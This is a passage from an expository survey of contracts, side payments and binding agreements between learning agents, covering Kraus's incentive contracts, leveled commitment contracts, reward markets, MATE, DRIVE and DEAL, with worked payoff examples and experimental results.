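A flat wage of 3 would cover the cost of high effort, but the contractor would choose low effort, which would leave it 2 instead of 1 after costs. Kraus instead has the manager pay 1.25 if the dig is worth 8 and 3.25 if it is worth 10. The expected payment is then 3 for high effort and 1.75 for low effort, so after costs the contractor expects 1 from high effort and 0.75 from low effort. This meets the two conditions for any such contract: the contractor expects at least as much as its outside option, and no other level of effort would give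 it more.

Under this contract the manager keeps 6.75 whatever happens, while the contractor's pay rises and falls with the full value of the dig. In effect, the contractor buys the minerals in advance for 6.75. This suits a risk-neutral agent, which considers only its average reward, as the standard reinforcement-learning agent does. A risk-averse contractor would require extra pay for bearing the risk, which the manager would have to weigh against the stronger incentive.

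Whether monitoring is worthwhile also depends on the contractor's attitude to risk. *An overview of incentive contracting* (Kraus, 1996) reports a finding from economics that monitoring effort brings no gain when the contractor is risk neutral, because payment by result already provides the right incentive. A manager may therefore have no reason to watch a risk-neutral contractor or control how it works, provided that the result can be measured and the contractor can absorb its losses. If the worst result in the example were worth less than 6.75, the contractor would have to pay the manager. Monitoring can help when the contractor is risk averse.

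The contractor may also know something that the manager does not, such as how hard the ground is, and may gain by lying about it. Kraus describes how the manager can address this by offering a menu of contracts designed so that each type of contractor does best by picking the one meant for it. The choice reveals the contractor's type. For this to work, the manager must commit not to use that information to reopen the deal, although it will often have an incentive to do so.

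If two robots work as a team and tip their minerals into the same truck, the manager can see the total but not how much each one dug. In the 1993 paper, Kraus suggests paying each robot an agreed sum if the total reaches a target and paying neither if it falls short. Under this contract, a robot no longer gains by shirking while its partner works, but it may still work for no pay if its partner shirks. The robots therefore face a Stag Hunt, in which each has reason to work only if it expects its partner to work too.

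### Paying to leave

In the 1996 paper, Kraus uses the same payoffs, now for two rubbish-collecting robots, to calculate the value of a right to leave a contract. The contractor discovers the state of the site after signing and works hard only where that affects the result. If it has to stay, the manager can pay 1.75 for the poorer result and 2.75 for the better one, and expects to keep 7.125. But in six of the eight possible states, the contractor ends up with 0.75, when it could have had 1 elsewhere. If it is free to leave after seeing the state of the site, the manager has to add 0.25 to both payments and expects to keep 6.875. The contractor does the same work either way, so the right to leave transfers 0.25 from the manager to the contractor.

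Leaving a contract can also increase the agents' total payoff when one of them finds a better opportunity. A binding contract prevents that agent from taking it, but a contract that either side can drop without penalty gives the other side no security. In the 1990s, Sandholm and Lesser's *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* proposed letting each side leave at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in the contract. The penalty sets the level of commitment, from none when it is zero to full when it is too high for leaving ever to be profitable.

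Suppose a worker agrees to do a job worth 8 to the buyer for a price of 6. The worker has time for only one job, and the worker's costs are the same for any job, so we can ignore them. Another buyer then offers the worker 12 for a different job.

- With a penalty of 2, the worker leaves, because 12 − 2 = 10 is more than 6. The first buyer receives 2, exactly what it would have gained from the job. Together they have 12 instead of 8.
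- With a penalty of 10, the worker stays, because 12 − 10 = 2 is less than 6. The better opportunity goes to waste.

The penalty of 2 works well because it equals the first buyer's gain from the contract. The worker leaves only for offers above 8, which is what its time is worth to that buyer. If the penalty were 1, the worker would also leave for an offer of 7.50, and the worker and first buyer together would be worse off. The right penalty may be hard to find, since the buyer has a reason to exaggerate what the job is worth to it.

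*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives three reasons why it is often impractical for automated agents to write contracts that specify what happens after every possible event. The parties may not know everything that could happen, the number of combinations of events soon becomes unmanageable, and one side may lie about an event that only it can observe. Under a leveled commitment contract, an agent can withdraw by paying a penalty, without proving that any event occurred. It can also take on a large job before it has found subcontractors for every part, because it knows what withdrawing will cost if it can't find them.

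However, agents may stay in a contract that they would both be better off ending. An agent whose partner leaves first is released without paying and also collects a penalty, so each has a reason to wait. Sandholm and Lesser show that penalties for leaving can still help. In their example, a buyer expects to find another worker at a price between 0 and 100, and the worker expects another offer between 0 and 110, with all values in each range equally likely. On average, the buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the worker expects to earn 55, so no price in a binding contract can satisfy both.

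The buyer and the worker can agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the worker. The worker decides first. Because there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will leave and pay it 30, the worker leaves only for an offer above about 87, rather than the 72.5 it would require if it ignored that chance. Even so, the buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the worker's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because each can still take an unusually good outside offer. The calculation assumes that both know how likely the various offers are and that whoever leaves can be made to pay the penalty.

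### Limits on resources and time

A contract can also end when its budget runs out or its deadline passes. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) extends the idea behind the Contract Net by limiting the resources a language-model agent may use and how long it may run. The paper cites two agents that reportedly spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000.

Their contract has seven parts: the input, the required output, the tools the agent may use, a resource budget, a duration, the criteria for success, and the conditions that end the contract early. The budget can cover web searches, money and tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). An agent can issue subcontracts, but their combined budgets may not exceed its own.

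In one test, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, they used 90% fewer tokens than with no token limit and up to six rounds, but solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. Ye and Tan report that this drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to show that the limits had no effect on how many problems the agents solved.

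Enforcement is also imperfect because the software can count the tokens used in a call to the model only after the call ends. It can block the next call but can't stop one that is using too many tokens. In a test with teams of three agents, one agent used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token allowance before the system halted it.

Ye and Tan give the agent a budget but no payment for the work. The agent gains nothing under these terms by doing the work well, so a self-interested agent would still need a payment of the kind Kraus designed.

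### Four tests of autonomy

How much autonomy an agent gives up in a contract depends on whether it keeps its own goal, whether it chooses to enter, whether it chooses its own actions during the agreement, and whether it can leave.

Both subcontracting and employment can leave an agent's goal unchanged. Kraus's digging robot has the same utility function before, during and after the job, and the payment only changes which action serves it best. An employed agent can also keep its goal, although following orders may serve that goal only by earning the wage. In Smith's network, by contrast, the designers gave the nodes a common purpose from the start.

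An agent enters a contract freely if it can refuse and still have its outside option. Kraus's contracts meet this condition because the expected payment has to match that option. This protects the agent little when the option is poor. If many contractors compete for one job, the manager only has to pay the lowest amount that any of them will accept, and an agent with nothing else to do may accept very little.

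The two forms differ mainly in who chooses the actions. A subcontractor paid by result decides how to produce it, whereas an employee lets the employer choose from an agreed set of actions. The larger the set, the more control the employee gives up. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, leaving out task 3 removes the order that the worker had most reason to fear. By contrast, under some learned fixed-term agreements, an agent hands over the choice of every action until the term ends. A subcontract that specifies each step of the work can also come close to employment.

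An agent's freedom to leave depends more on the penalty for leaving than on the form of the contract. A subcontractor facing the penalty of 10 in the example above is less free to leave than an employee who can quit for a penalty of 2. Some agreements between programs may allow no exit at all, because one program has already given another control over its actions. The length of the term then matters most, since the program regains control only when the term ends.

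## Paying another agent for an action or a share of reward

The shortest contract between two agents covers a single step. One agent pays another for one action, and neither owes the other anything after the payment. An agent can also sell a share of its next reward without requiring any action from the buyer. Both trades leave each agent in control of its own actions, so they are a good test of whether payment alone can produce cooperation.

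### Adding a market to a Markov game

Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Market Games*, define a stochastic market game as a Markov game with two additions. Each agent has a set of market actions, such as offering to pay or offering to sell, alongside its ordinary actions. A market function then moves reward between the agents according to the offers they made. In symbols, the game is (G, A₁ᵐ, …, Aₙᵐ, M). G is the original Markov game, and Aᵢᵐ is the set of market actions open to agent i. M takes the state, the market actions and the rewards, and returns a new reward for each agent. Each step of the game goes as follows:

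1. Every agent chooses an ordinary action and a market action at the same time.
2. The environment moves to its next state and gives each agent a reward.
3. The market function finds the offers that match and transfers the payments.
4. Each agent learns from the reward it has after the transfers.

Trading created no new reward in the experiments. An agent could pay only when it had earned something. Until then, its debt was recorded on a balance sheet, and it could still be unpaid when the episode ended. The environment acted as a trusted third party that checked whether the seller had delivered and then transferred the reward. This solves the commitment problem for a payment the agent has already offered, but the agent doesn't have to repeat its offer at the next step.

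### Paying for a single action

In action trading, an agent names an action it wants another agent to take. It pays the other agent a price p only if that agent takes the action in the same step.

*Dezentrale Marktmechanismen zur Förderung kooperativen Verhaltens in selbstinteressierten Multiagentensystemen* (Schmid, 2023), a German doctoral dissertation on these markets, gives the example of a coin worth 1 to a yellow agent and 2 to a blue one. As with the two robots sharing a charging point, each gets it half the time without a deal, and blue can pay yellow to stay away. Any price between 0.5 and 1 makes both better off. Schmid sets the price at 1, which leaves blue no better off than without a deal.

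In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), defecting gains an agent 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. A payment for cooperating therefore has to exceed 2 to make cooperation dominant. Suppose each agent promises to pay 2.5 if the other cooperates. The payoffs are then:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
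| **Row defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

With these promises, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel, so each still receives a reward of 3.

### Why agents may not make the right promises

The calculation above takes the two promises as given. Self-interested agents would choose their own promises, and they may not choose these.

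Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will contract their way to an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) examines this claim in a two-stage model. The players first announce payments that depend on how they will play, all enforceable by a court, and then play the game with the altered payoffs. Every player knows all the payoffs, and contracts cost nothing to write. Even so, the players do not always reach an efficient outcome, because each uses its promises to steer the others to its own advantage.

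In the table above, suppose the row agent still promises 2.5 if both cooperate, but only 1.1 if the column agent cooperates while row defects. Column still does best by cooperating, because it then gets 3 instead of 2.5 if row cooperates and 1.1 instead of 1 if row defects. But row now prefers to defect, because it gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 3. The total falls from 6 to 5, and column is left with 1.1. Column could rewrite its own promise in the same way, so a pair of equal promises is not an equilibrium.

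Jackson and Wilkie give the example of a public good whose first unit is worth 4 to each of two people and whose second is worth 3, while contributing a unit costs 5. These numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma. Jackson and Wilkie find that promised payments fail to produce efficient outcomes in voluntary contributions to a public good and in competition between firms that choose how much to produce. Promises can lead to efficient outcomes in some versions of the tragedy of the commons and in competition between firms that choose prices. They can also do harm, since allowing them eliminates every efficient equilibrium in some games. The results are more favourable with three or more players.

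Earlier economists had found that offers to match another person's contribution lead to efficient outcomes. Jackson and Wilkie explain that those models allowed only certain kinds of promise, and that players would use other kinds if they could. This suggests restricting the contracts that agents may offer. Action trading does this to some extent, because the designer sets the price and an agent cannot make its payment depend on its own actions. The second restriction rules out the trick with the 1.1.

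*Alternate contracts for side payments* shows that two players who take turns making binding offers can do better, in a particular sense of efficiency, than players who make them simultaneously. Requiring both agents to accept a single contract would also help, because Row could not then cut its payment alone, and if it refused to sign, it would get 1 instead of 3.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when players can agree on payments that depend on their actions, any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the original game can become an equilibrium. In the paper's tests, all six language models defected in one-off dilemmas. Of the four remedies tested, contracts and delegation to a mediator led to the most cooperation.

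### Selling a share of future reward

In shareholding, one agent signals that it is willing to sell a share of its reward, and another signals that it wants to buy. If the two signals coincide, the buyer gets the right to a fixed fraction of the seller's reward, called the dividend. The payment does not depend on any particular action. In Schmid's experiments, a share paid out once, from the seller's next positive reward, and then lapsed.

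Schmid and colleagues point out that an agent with a lot at stake may gain by giving away shares of its reward, since any agent that holds a share has a reason to help it succeed, or at least not to interfere.

Suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma swap a fraction s of their rewards, so that each keeps 1 − s of its own and receives s of the other's. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5(1 − s) by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good once s reaches 0.4. Against a defector, it gets 5s by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so s only has to reach 0.2. Cooperation is therefore dominant whenever the agents swap more than 40% of their rewards.

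*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) extends this idea to social dilemmas in general. It proves that a dilemma always disappears if every agent gives away a large enough proportion of its reward, and derives the smallest proportion needed. It also gives a method for finding the smallest set of transfers when any agent may give any amount to any other. The proportion that agents can keep measures how far individual and collective interests diverge. In the example above it is 60%, and a greater temptation to defect would reduce it.

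Keeping the transfer small also preserves more of each agent's original goal. An agent that swaps shares can still choose any action and still maximises its own income, but part of that income now comes from the other agent's reward. If two agents swapped half of their rewards, they would receive identical amounts and maximise the same total. In a one-sided sale, by contrast, an agent that has sold most of its reward has little reason to earn any.

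### Trading in a factory and a refinery

Schmid compared the two trades in two simulated plants with 4, 8 and 16 agents. In the factory, each agent had a list of machines to visit and earned a reward only after visiting them all. A high-priority job earned 5 and a low-priority job 1. Each machine shut down for eight steps after use, so agents blocked one another, and episodes were too short for them to finish every job. The total reward was therefore higher if agents with low-priority jobs gave way.

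The refinery had two types of agent. A refiner could consume a raw unit, which earned it 0.02, or refine it, which earned it nothing. The other agents could consume only refined units, each of which earned them 5. Refining everything was best overall, but a refiner acting for itself would consume the raw units. A small share of the other agent's reward should be enough to change this. Since 0.02 is 0.4% of 5, a refiner gains by refining a unit if it receives slightly more than 0.4% of the reward of the agent that consumes it.

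The agents learned independently, using one of two standard algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) use a neural network to estimate the action values described in the first section. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Schmid averaged the results over 30 training runs.

| | Shareholding | Action trading |
|---|---|---|
| **DQN** | Near the best possible total at every size, with the fastest and steadiest learning overall | Lower than shareholding with 4 factory agents, almost identical with 16 |
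| **PPO** | Also near the best possible total, but slower; reached it with 4 refinery agents | No better than learning without a market |

The two algorithms did comparatively poorly without a market. So did a third method, MADDPG, which trains the agents with the help of a central network. Its results got worse as training went on.

Schmid suggests that PPO struggled with action trading because it gave the agents too many options. An agent with four ordinary actions can pair each one with an offer to any other agent for one of that agent's four actions. Even when limited to one offer per step, it has 52 options in a group of 4 and 244 in a group of 16, compared with 32 and 128 under shareholding. This may be part of the explanation, but DQN learned more steadily with action trading in the factory as the group grew, even though the number of options also grew. Schmid also tuned the settings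 of both algorithms by hand, so the table is better evidence that markets can help than that one algorithm suits them better.

In the factory with eight agents, higher prices and dividends moved more of the total reward to agents with low-priority jobs, as one would expect if those agents were being paid to wait. The size of the dividend affected both this division and the total reward more than the price of an action did. Higher dividends reduced the total, possibly because a high dividend leaves the seller with little to gain from finishing its job. At every price tested, however, the total was higher with a market than without one.

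Schmid knew what each job was worth and set all of these prices in advance, without any negotiation between the agents. Agents in a real market would often not know what a job is worth.

### Trading too much and ceasing to pay

Two problems appeared in the Coin Game, in which agents, each with its own colour, collect coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent should therefore be willing to pay up to 2 to protect a coin of its colour, and a rival should accept anything above 1 to leave it alone. Schmid set the price at 1.25.

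In early runs, the agents stopped pursuing coins and passed reward back and forth instead. These trades could not increase the group's total reward, because every payment one agent received came from another. Schmid suspects that the traded rewards overwhelmed the reward for the task. The price of 1.25 may have made this worse, since an agent earned more from a sale than from a coin. Schmid solved the problem by capping each agent's spending at 2.5 per new coin, enough for two payments.

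Trading helped once the cap was in place. After 1,000 episodes of training, two agents with a market collected about 12 coins per episode, and the rightful owner took nearly two-thirds of them. Agents without a market collected more than 30, but they took so many of each other's coins that their combined reward never stayed above zero. The trading agents were still far from the best result. If owners take two-thirds of 12 coins, the total reward is about 4, compared with 12 if they take them all. In a version with four agents, owners took almost 80% of the coins with a market and under 40% without one.

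The second problem was that the number of trades rose steeply early in training and then fell, to about five per episode with two agents and fewer than five with four. Schmid attributes the fall to the sellers having become conditioned. A seller that has often been paid to keep away from a coin learns to do so even without an offer. The buyer discovers this through its occasional random choices and stops paying the 1.25. Eventually the seller learns that keeping away no longer earns a payment and goes back to taking coins, so the buyer has to start paying again.

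The speed of this cycle depends on how fast the agents learn. Schmid prevented the cycle by steadily reducing how often the agents tried random actions. This made the results more stable, but some of the cooperation at the end of training may have been a habit that sellers continued without being paid, because they had little chance to unlearn it.

The timing of the offers helps to explain why buyers stop making them. Jackson and Wilkie's players hear every promise before they act. In Schmid's market, the buyer makes its offer at the same moment as the seller chooses its action, so the offer can't influence that choice, only what the seller expects in future. A buyer that drops its offer saves the payment immediately and suffers the consequences later, if at all. The commitment problem therefore remains, even though the environment enforces every payment that falls due. Schmid's remedy was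 an agreement that binds both agents for a fixed term.

### Penalties as negative prices

Positive prices can work well when one agent has something to sell and the other has a reason to buy. Schmid tested this in a simple game with two equilibria, one with a much lower total reward than the other. Without a market, two Q-learning agents moved towards the worse equilibrium. At a price of 1, the second agent learned to choose the action that led to the better one, and the first agent was still paying for that action in most steps when training ended.

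In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Schmid and colleagues found that only a negative price increased cooperation. With a negative price, an agent that names an action takes reward from any agent that performs it, so the payment becomes a fine. At a price of −1.9, Q-learning agents consistently cooperated after about 500 steps. Without a market, they usually ended up defecting.

This may seem odd, because fines and payments can create the same incentives. Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent fines the other 2.5 for defecting instead of paying it 2.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, neither pays a fine and each gets 3. If both defect, the fines cancel and each gets 1. If only one defects, it pays 2.5 of its 5 to the other, and both end up with 2.5. These payoffs are the same as in the earlier table.

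Agents have more incentive to withdraw payments than fines. An agent that pays for cooperation can save 2.5 by withdrawing its offer just as the other cooperates, whereas an agent that fines defection gains nothing by withdrawing and would lose income if the other defected. Fines are therefore easier for self-interested learners to sustain in a symmetric dilemma, where a payment scheme would need both agents to keep paying.

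In the dissertation, Schmid extended these penalties to a many-player prisoner's dilemma and trained up to 128 agents independently. The penalties made the agents cooperate much more.

An agent that can fine any action can also fine cooperation, and it would profit whenever the other agent cooperated. A practical system would have to limit fines to actions that the agents had agreed to rule out. Fines also take away more autonomy than payments do. An agent can ignore an offer of payment and be no worse off, but a fine makes its preferred action less rewarding whether or not it agreed to the rule.

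### Changing payoffs and private rewards

A fixed price can stop working when the payoffs change. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma doubles, an agent gains 4 by defecting against a cooperator, and a payment of 2.5 no longer offsets that gain. In two related protocols, agents exchange rewards directly with their neighbours, which is meant to remove the need for a market or a central authority. One of the protocols also adjusts the amounts automatically.

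In *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) propose MATE, a protocol in which agents in effect thank one another with reward tokens. After each step, an agent checks whether it is doing at least as well as it expected. In one version, it adds its latest reward to the discounted value of its new situation and subtracts the value of its old one. If the result is zero or more, it sends each neighbour a token worth a fixed reward x. The neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It sends back +x if it passes the check and −x if it fails, which penalises the first agent. An agent that profits at a neighbour's expense is therefore likely to lose reward when it sends a token.

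*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the token still has to be the right size. In a prisoner's dilemma, its size x must be at least P − S and at least a third of T − R. With the payoffs used here, x must therefore be at least 1, and at least 2 if the payoffs double.

Their alternative, DRIVE, replaces the token with the difference between two agents' rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts it from its own recent average reward and returns the result. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour adjusts its reward by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a defector earns 5 while exploiting an agent whose average reward is 0, the reply is −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the exploited agent with 5.

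The table shows what one agent receives under each protocol, using a token of 1.5 for MATE.

| | Original game | MATE | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **It alone cooperates** | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| **It alone defects** | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation is dominant under both protocols. But with MATE, two cooperating agents receive a total of 12 in a game that produces only 6. The extra reward is harmless as a training signal, but if the tokens stood for money, someone would have to supply it. DRIVE keeps the total reward for each outcome the same as in the original game. Doubling the original payoffs also doubles every DRIVE payoff, so cooperation remains dominant without retuning.

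Altmann and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and Harvest, a game in which 12 agents can exhaust a shared supply of apples. When rewards stayed constant, both protocols produced high levels of cooperation in the larger games. The researchers then made rewards grow steadily, grow in jumps, decay or oscillate during training. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE, whose token stayed at 1, coped only with steady growth in Harvest. In some of the other tests, it did worse than agents with no incentives to cooperate.

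DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully, but self-interested agents have reason to misreport them. Suppose two agents cooperate and earn 3 each, but one reports an average of 0. Its reply is then −3, which lowers its partner's reward to 0 and raises its own to 6. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation. An agent could also refuse to deduct a penalty from its own reward, since no outside party makes the transfer. The action market avoids both problems because the environment can observe the action being paid for and transfers the reward itself.

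## Agreements that hand over control for a fixed term

In an action market, a buyer can stop paying once the seller has learned to cooperate. *Distributed Emergent Agreements with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmid, Belzner, Linnhoff-Popien and colleagues, 2021) introduces Distributed Emergent Agreement Learning (DEAL), which solves this commitment problem by binding both agents for a fixed number of steps. One agent pays another to give way, and a program chooses both agents' actions until the agreement ends, an arrangement similar to temporary employment.

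### Two phases of training

In the first phase, the agents share an environment but cannot make agreements. Each learns its own action values, Q(s,a), and the system stores them for later use.

In the second phase, the agents train again in the same environment with some extra options. Alongside each ordinary action, an agent can make an offer, accept offers or do neither. An agreement then works as follows:

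1. The buyer makes an offer to a particular agent. If that agent chooses to accept in the same step, it becomes the seller and the agreement begins.
2. The program takes over both agents. It gives the buyer the action with the highest stored value and the seller the action with the lowest.
3. At every step, the program works out what the seller has lost and adds it to the buyer's debt.
4. When the term ends, both agents choose their own actions again, and the buyer pays its debt out of its reward.

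The rule that the seller must take its worst action is meant for agents competing for a resource, where only one can follow its best plan and the other has to get out of the way.

An agent can hold several agreements at once if it has the same role in all of them. A buyer chooses whom to approach, because it may be competing only with its neighbours, while a seller accepts offers from anyone. With four agents and four ordinary actions, these rules limit an agent to 20 options per step, fewer than half as many as under action trading.

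### Calculating the compensation

The seller's compensation for step t is

cₜ = max Q(sₜ,a) − min Q(sₜ,a),

where the maximum and minimum are over the seller's possible actions. If its best action is worth 4.0 and its worst 2.5, the buyer owes it 1.5. An immediate payment of 1.5 makes the seller indifferent between the two, since 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0.

If the buyer pays n steps later, it owes cₜ/γⁿ, because the seller values later rewards less. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a debt of 1.5 grows to 1.5/0.95², or about 1.66, after two steps. If the buyer pays 1 immediately, the remaining 0.5 grows to about 0.55 over the same two steps.

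A small payment can be enough when the buyer has much more at stake than the seller. Suppose a factory agent is ten steps from finishing a job worth 1. At γ = 0.95, the job's current value is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the agent steps off its route, it finishes two steps later and the value falls to about 0.54, so its compensation is about 0.06. If this spares another agent, also ten steps from finishing, a two-step delay on a job worth 5, that agent gains about 0.29 and still has 0.23 after paying.

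The formula assumes that the seller returns to its best policy after one bad action, but it also works for longer terms if the stored values are exact. Suppose an agent loses 0.5 per step until it finishes a job four steps away, with no discounting. Each step in the wrong direction makes it finish two steps later, so it loses another 1. After two such steps, the job takes eight steps instead of four, and the agent loses 4 instead of 2. The two payments of 1 cover exactly this difference.

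### Tests with two agents

The first tests used a small version of the factory from the previous section, with a 5 × 5 grid and three machines. Each agent had a job that required three machine visits, and the agent lost reward at every step until the job was finished. Agents usually lost more per step on high-priority jobs than on low-priority ones. The researchers trained deep Q-networks for 4,000 episodes, then ran 100 test episodes for each setting.

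The experiments varied how long a machine shut down after use, from 6 to 12 steps. The average total reward was higher with DEAL at every setting. This advantage did not clearly grow with longer shutdowns, even though they should increase competition for the machines.

The researchers also kept the penalty for a high-priority job at 0.5 per step while lowering the penalty for a low-priority job from 0.5 to 0.01. Agents made more agreements as the gap widened, which is consistent with agents buying priority when they had more at stake. In an analysis of one trained network, the agent's successful offers came mainly in episodes where it had a high-priority job, which supports this explanation.

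DEAL had the higher average reward in five of these six settings, including the one with equal costs. Neither job is more urgent in that setting, so part of the advantage may come from something other than differences in urgency. During an agreement, the buyer follows a policy stored from the first phase, which may be better than the one it is still learning. DEAL agents also get two rounds of training instead of one.

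A test of other rules for the seller suggests that giving way matters. The seller took its second-, third- or fourth-lowest-valued action, or a random one. It has four possible moves, so the fourth-lowest is its highest-valued one, and under that rule both agents follow their stored policies and neither gives way. The original rule produced the highest average reward and the most agreements, and random actions did worst.

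The researchers tested whether agents have an incentive to use DEAL by pairing policies trained with and without it and running 250 episodes per pairing. The table lists the average reward for agent 1, then agent 2.

| | Agent 2 uses DEAL | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses DEAL** | −3.0, −3.3 | −6.8, −4.5 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | −4.3, −5.9 | −5.1, −3.9 |

Both agents do best when both use DEAL, and neither then gains by dropping it alone. But when neither uses it, neither gains by adopting it alone, so the choice resembles a Stag Hunt. When the partner was unwilling to make agreements, an agent trained with DEAL did worse than one trained without it, perhaps because it had learned to rely on them.

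### Tests with up to 16 agents

The larger tests used a 12 × 8 grid with walls, four machines and 4, 8 or 16 agents. In each episode, one agent had a high-priority job, which earned 5 only if that agent finished first. The other jobs earned 1 no matter when their agents finished them.

Over 30 training runs, PPO with DEAL earned the highest total reward at every group size, at or near the best possible total. DQN with DEAL earned less, and both algorithms did comparatively poorly without agreements. DEAL may have suited PPO better than action trading did because DEAL has fewer options, but it also adjusts the price to the situation.

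Low-priority agents received a larger share of the total reward as the group grew. This is consistent with a market in which more sellers collect payments, but it could also have happened because more agents were finishing jobs worth 1.

The agreements in these larger tests lasted only one step, so the results show that agents will repeatedly sell control that briefly, but not that they would sell it for longer. When agreements are this short, DEAL is close to action trading, except that the seller has to agree before it acts.

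The researchers also mixed agents trained with and without DEAL in groups of 16, running 1,000 test episodes for each mix. Individual rewards generally rose with the number of DEAL agents, which the researchers took as a sign that using DEAL is individually rational. This does not follow, because rewards also rise with the number of cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent still gains by defecting. A better test would compare one agent's reward with and without DEAL while the other agents stayed the same. Some agents earned more in certain mixed groups.

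### Problems with the compensation

The formula sets the price without bargaining, covering the seller's estimated loss and leaving the whole surplus to the buyer. In the factory example, the buyer keeps 0.23 and the seller ends up no better off than if it had refused. When agents change roles from one episode to the next, each can still gain on average from the times it is the buyer. An agent that always had low-priority jobs would gain nothing from exact compensation, so it would have no reason to learn to accept. It could profit only by selling to several buyers at once, giving way once and collecting full compensation from each.

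DEAL also works badly in a symmetric dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, agents learning alone come to defect, and against a defector an agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Under an agreement based on those values, the buyer defects and the seller cooperates. The buyer gets 5 and pays the seller 1, so the buyer ends with 4 and the seller with 1. Their total of 5 is more than the 2 from mutual defection but less than the 6 from mutual cooperation. The agreement cannot produce mutual cooperation because it makes the buyer take its own best action, which is to defect.

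A side-payment method can avoid this by choosing all players' actions together. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) describes a method that finds a cooperative joint action for each state and calculates transfers that make it individually rational for every player. The transfers add up to zero, at least on average, so they need no outside funding.

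Taking the worst action can also hurt the seller more than giving way would. If waiting one step were enough to let the other agent pass, the factory seller would lose about 0.03 by waiting, instead of 0.06 by taking the worst action. The buyer would pay the extra 0.03 for a detour that helped nobody. In a more dangerous environment, the rule could require an action that wrecks the seller.

The formula also depends on accurate values. Suppose a seller's four actions are all worth 3, but its estimates range from 2.8 to 3.2. The buyer then owes 0.4 even though the seller lost nothing. Because the formula uses the highest and lowest estimates, random errors tend to make the compensation too high. The values can also go out of date, because the agents learn them before they can make agreements and may behave differently once they can.

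In the larger tests, the values came from the Q-network that had earned the most in the first phase. PPO does not learn action values, so PPO agents received compensation based on another algorithm's estimates. If agents supplied their own values, a seller would have a reason to exaggerate the difference between its best and worst actions.

The seller may not receive the compensation, because any unpaid debt lapses when the episode ends. If a seller has only an 80% chance of receiving 1.5, the promise is worth 1.2 and no longer covers its loss. Increasing the debt to adjust for delay makes late debts harder to pay. At γ = 0.95, a debt doubles about every 14 steps, and an episode in the larger factory can last 200 steps.

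Agents could avoid this by paying from money they already hold. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a balance of virtual money that is separate from its reward and limits what it can spend. A buyer can then pay before its own job has earned anything. The balance also records past dealings, since an agent that has helped others has more to spend.

Without money, a seller may have to rely on the other agent to return the favour. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, agent A gives up 0.1 so that agent B gains 1, and B then takes an action that gives A 9. This is an equilibrium if B helps only when A has helped first. But B loses nothing by repaying A. If it lost even a little, it would have no reason to repay in the last step.

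### What the agents learn and what the designers fix

DEAL agents learn when to make and accept offers, and buyers learn whom to approach. Linhoff-Popien and colleagues therefore call the agreements emergent. Agreements became more common as costs diverged, which suggests that the agents learned when a deal was worthwhile. The designers decided everything else, including how long an agreement lasts, what each side does, how much the buyer owes and what happens to unpaid debts.

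Agents in DEAL cannot break an agreement, because the program carries out the actions itself. DEAL therefore shows what agents can gain when they don't have to solve the commitment problem themselves. Companies sharing a factory would each have to let an outside program control their robots, or enforce the agreement some other way.

Agents can also learn what terms to propose. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the environment makes them carry it out; otherwise, they all act freely. The agents don't pay each other. When an agent learns what to propose, it takes into account how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit.

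In a prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it. Agents using contracts based on reward transfers ended up defecting, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts. In a game about contributing to a common pot, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents agreed on their joint plans more than 99% of the time.

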